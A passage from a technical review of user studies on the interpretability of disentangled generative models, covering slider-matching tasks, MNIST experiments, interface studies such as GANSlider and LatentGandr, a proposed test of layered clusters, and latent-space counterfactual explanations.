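$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

For each dataset, the study compared an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder and a model whose latent variables were the true factors. It recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Thirty did the slider task, 15 per dataset, with five targets for each model.

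| Dataset | Model | DCI-D | Targets matched | Seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 81 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 97 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 49 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 99 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 53 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 70 |

On both datasets, people matched more targets with models that had a higher DCI-D. The gap between the autoencoder and the true factors is far too large to be due to chance. People's times were less consistently related to DCI-D, and on Sinelines they were fastest with the variational autoencoder.

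The variational autoencoders for dSprites and Sinelines had the same DCI-D, but users found the dSprites model harder to use. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its difficulty at 6.2, close to the autoencoder's 6.9. They rated the Sinelines model at 4.1, almost the same as the true factors' 4.0. In a think-aloud pilot with three students, one found that two variables of the dSprites model moved the shape diagonally, while another quickly found separate controls for slope and height in the Sinelines model. Differences in the data and the people may explain part of the contrast, but a score that counts mixed factors doesn't show how confusing people will find the mixture.

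### Guessing one latent variable from examples

The other 60 participants did a more conventional test. They saw an image and guessed whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed either sweeps of that variable or groups of example images for each of the three levels.

This test failed to identify which models people could understand. With example images from Sinelines, participants were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. The students in the pilot said they had matched pictures without working out what the variable did. The autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching was trivial. Some true factors were hard to guess because their lowest and highest values look the same, such as rotations near 0 and 360 degrees.

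The layout also affected how well participants recognised the variables. When each sweep ran from left to right, participants struggled to recognise a variable that moved the shape from left to right, but they were almost always right about vertical movement.

These results weaken the evidence from published grids of samples. Researchers have named the layers and clusters of VLAC and MFCVAE by looking at similar pictures, but people can evidently sort such pictures correctly without understanding the latent variable they illustrate.

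### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Ross and colleagues recruited another group through Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 105 people, 15 for each of seven models. Five of the models had five latent variables. One was InfoGAN, a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Another was a β-TCVAE with an extra discrete variable that received the digit label during training.

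People matched 38% of targets with the autoencoder, 40% with the variational autoencoder, 51% with InfoGAN, 62% with the β-TCVAE and 73% with the label-trained β-TCVAE. Ross and colleagues conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic data also make models of real data more interpretable.

The evidence is much stronger for the label-trained model than for the unsupervised ones. Ross and colleagues ran 435 statistical tests, so they set a strict significance threshold of $p = 0.00011$. The label-trained model beat the autoencoder at that threshold on the error that users accumulated while working, but not on the share of targets matched ($p = 0.0006$). The unsupervised β-TCVAE also did better than the autoencoder, but the published averages and spreads imply a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02, which is suggestive at best.

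The β-TCVAE also reconstructs digits less accurately than the autoencoder, so it may produce a narrower range of images, which would make a target easier to match by luck. Ross and colleagues answer that the label-trained model reconstructs better than the plain β-TCVAE, and users still did better with it. This is a good reply for the label-trained model, but it doesn't explain why users did better with the plain β-TCVAE than with the autoencoder.

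The analysis excluded users who matched none of the seven targets. With ten latent variables, this removed 58% of the autoencoder's users but only 12% of the label-trained model's, so the real gap between the two models is probably wider than the published figures of 35% and 71% suggest.

Ten students also worked on MNIST while thinking aloud, and they could type a name for each control. This tests names better than having one research group label its own figures, because the students worked independently. For the label-trained model, several chose similar names, such as "rotation" and "skew". For the β-TCVAE, many names described digits turning into each other, such as "6-7" and "3-5-6", which suggests that its variables mixed digit with style. With ten latent variables, students marked several controls "nothing" or "ignore", so they had noticed that some variables barely affected the image.

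### Limits of the slider task

The match percentage lets people succeed without understanding the controls. When the sliders made no sense to them, students moved one at a time and watched the percentage rise. Eight of the ten also complained that the percentage did not reflect how similar the images looked.

The task measures control more directly than prediction. A user sees the effect of each movement immediately and can correct a wrong guess, whereas the fourth premise requires the user to know the effect beforehand. Still, users improved most consistently on the models that seemed easiest to understand, so many probably learned what the controls did.

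Ross and colleagues warn that dozens of controls may overwhelm people. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) asked 138 participants to match faces made by StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. Each person completed tasks with one to ten sliders. Every additional slider led to 19% more actions and cut the odds of success by about 30%. Preview images along the sliders reduced the number of actions but did not make people measurably faster or more accurate. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at a time.

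MFCVAE has ten latent variables on MNIST and 29 on SVHN, so sliders alone would be a poor way to operate it. Users could instead choose one cluster from a menu for each of the two layers, without adjusting individual variables. Each menu would have 25 entries on MNIST, but the digit menu for SVHN would have 200.

### Human studies of layers and regions

*LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a latent space into neighbourhoods. A user picks a neighbourhood, then adjusts the image along the directions in which that neighbourhood's codes vary most. Participants recreated target images with this interface and with GANSlider's, and Li, Li and colleagues report that LatentGandr gave participants better control and understanding. Picking a neighbourhood resembles picking a component, but an algorithm finds the neighbourhoods after the model is trained, and they form a single partition.

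Two other studies give less direct evidence about whether people understand the variables. In *Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (2026), 40 people searched for target wheels by repeatedly choosing the best of four suggestions, so they never had to know what a latent variable did. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) asked just over 20 people to compare lists of concepts describing an image, which tests explanations of existing images rather than people's ability to control new ones.

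The closest test of layers comes from *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis* (2019), which asked 20 people which group of layers in StyleGAN, an earlier version of StyleGAN2, was best for changing each of four properties of a room. For layout, 95% chose the layers farthest from the finished image. For colour scheme, 75% chose the layers nearest to it. For objects, 90% agreed on an intermediate group, and 85% did so for attributes such as lighting.

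This is good evidence that people can recognise that different layers control different aspects of an image. But they judged changes they had already seen, and the researchers had used trained classifiers to find the directions of change. StyleGAN's layers also have no clusters.

No published study appears to have tested layered clusters with users. The design of Ross and colleagues could be adapted to do so:

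1. Let participants explore a trained model, such as MFCVAE on MNIST, by choosing a component for each layer and watching the image change.
2. Remove the examples. Show an unfamiliar image and announce which layer will switch to which component.
3. Before revealing the output, ask participants to pick it from four images. The wrong answers could show no change, a different component from the same layer, and the right component with the other layer's attribute changed as well.
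4. Repeat this for both layers and for all components, including those with mixed contents.

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Using the centre of the new component as its code would give each question one correct answer. Removing the examples matters because participants could otherwise match pictures, as they did when guessing a single latent variable.

A second group should take the same test with a single-layer model that has the same total number of components. If that group predicted equally well, the layers would not have helped. A third group could skip the exploration, to show how many answers people get right just by choosing the most plausible image.

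The groups would have to be larger than those of Ross and colleagues. If scores vary as much as theirs did, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, the smallest difference a study could reliably detect is about 26 points with 15 people per group and about 13 points with 60.

### Clusters and latent variables in explanations

Some models use latent clusters to explain decisions. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that generates counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for a classifier to decide differently. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn which changes would lead to approval.

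Their model gives each class its own set of components and trains on the labels that the classifier predicts. To explain a decision, it encodes the input as $z_x$ and moves in a straight line towards the centre $\mu_c$ of each component in the desired class:

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z_x + \tau\,\mu_c, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

Decoding points along the line gives a series of gradually changing examples. The first one the classifier assigns to the desired class is usually close to the original input, and later ones are more typical of that class. With three components per digit on MNIST, the model turned a 5 into three styles of 7, one of them with a crossbar. When Jiang, Leofante and colleagues penalized bright pixels in that area, the crossbar faded.

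On four tabular datasets, covering credit, wine, income and reoffending, the classifiers put every decoded centre in the intended class. Explanations that end at the centres also stay the same when the input changes slightly. This stability is automatic, because everyone seeking the same decision gets the same endpoints, however different their circumstances. The evaluation measured properties such as distance and plausibility but involved no users, so it doesn't show whether applicants would understand the advice or be able to act on it.

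*Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling* (Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns meanings to single latent variables. Its model, Aux-VAE, has one latent variable for each known physical factor and several more for everything else. During training, each known factor's variable has a narrow Gaussian prior centred on the factor's true value. Extra penalties discourage the other variables from encoding the same factor.

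Ganguli and colleagues tested Aux-VAE on simulated telescope images of galaxies. When they gave the model each galaxy's radius and two measures of its distortion, sweeping the three matching latent variables changed those properties. The remaining variables jointly encoded brightness in a form that was hard to separate. Given all five factors, Aux-VAE scored 0.88 on a new disentanglement measure, compared with 0.48 for a β-VAE. The measure rewards nearly the same correlations as the training penalties, so the sweeps are more convincing than the score. Ganguli and colleagues did not test the model with astronomers.

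The explanation method needs a classifier's labels and Aux-VAE needs measurements of the factors, so some of their latent structure has an intended meaning before training begins. VLAC and MFCVAE train without either, so their users have to work out what each layer and cluster means, as an astronomer would with the Aux-VAE variables that have no meaning set in advance.
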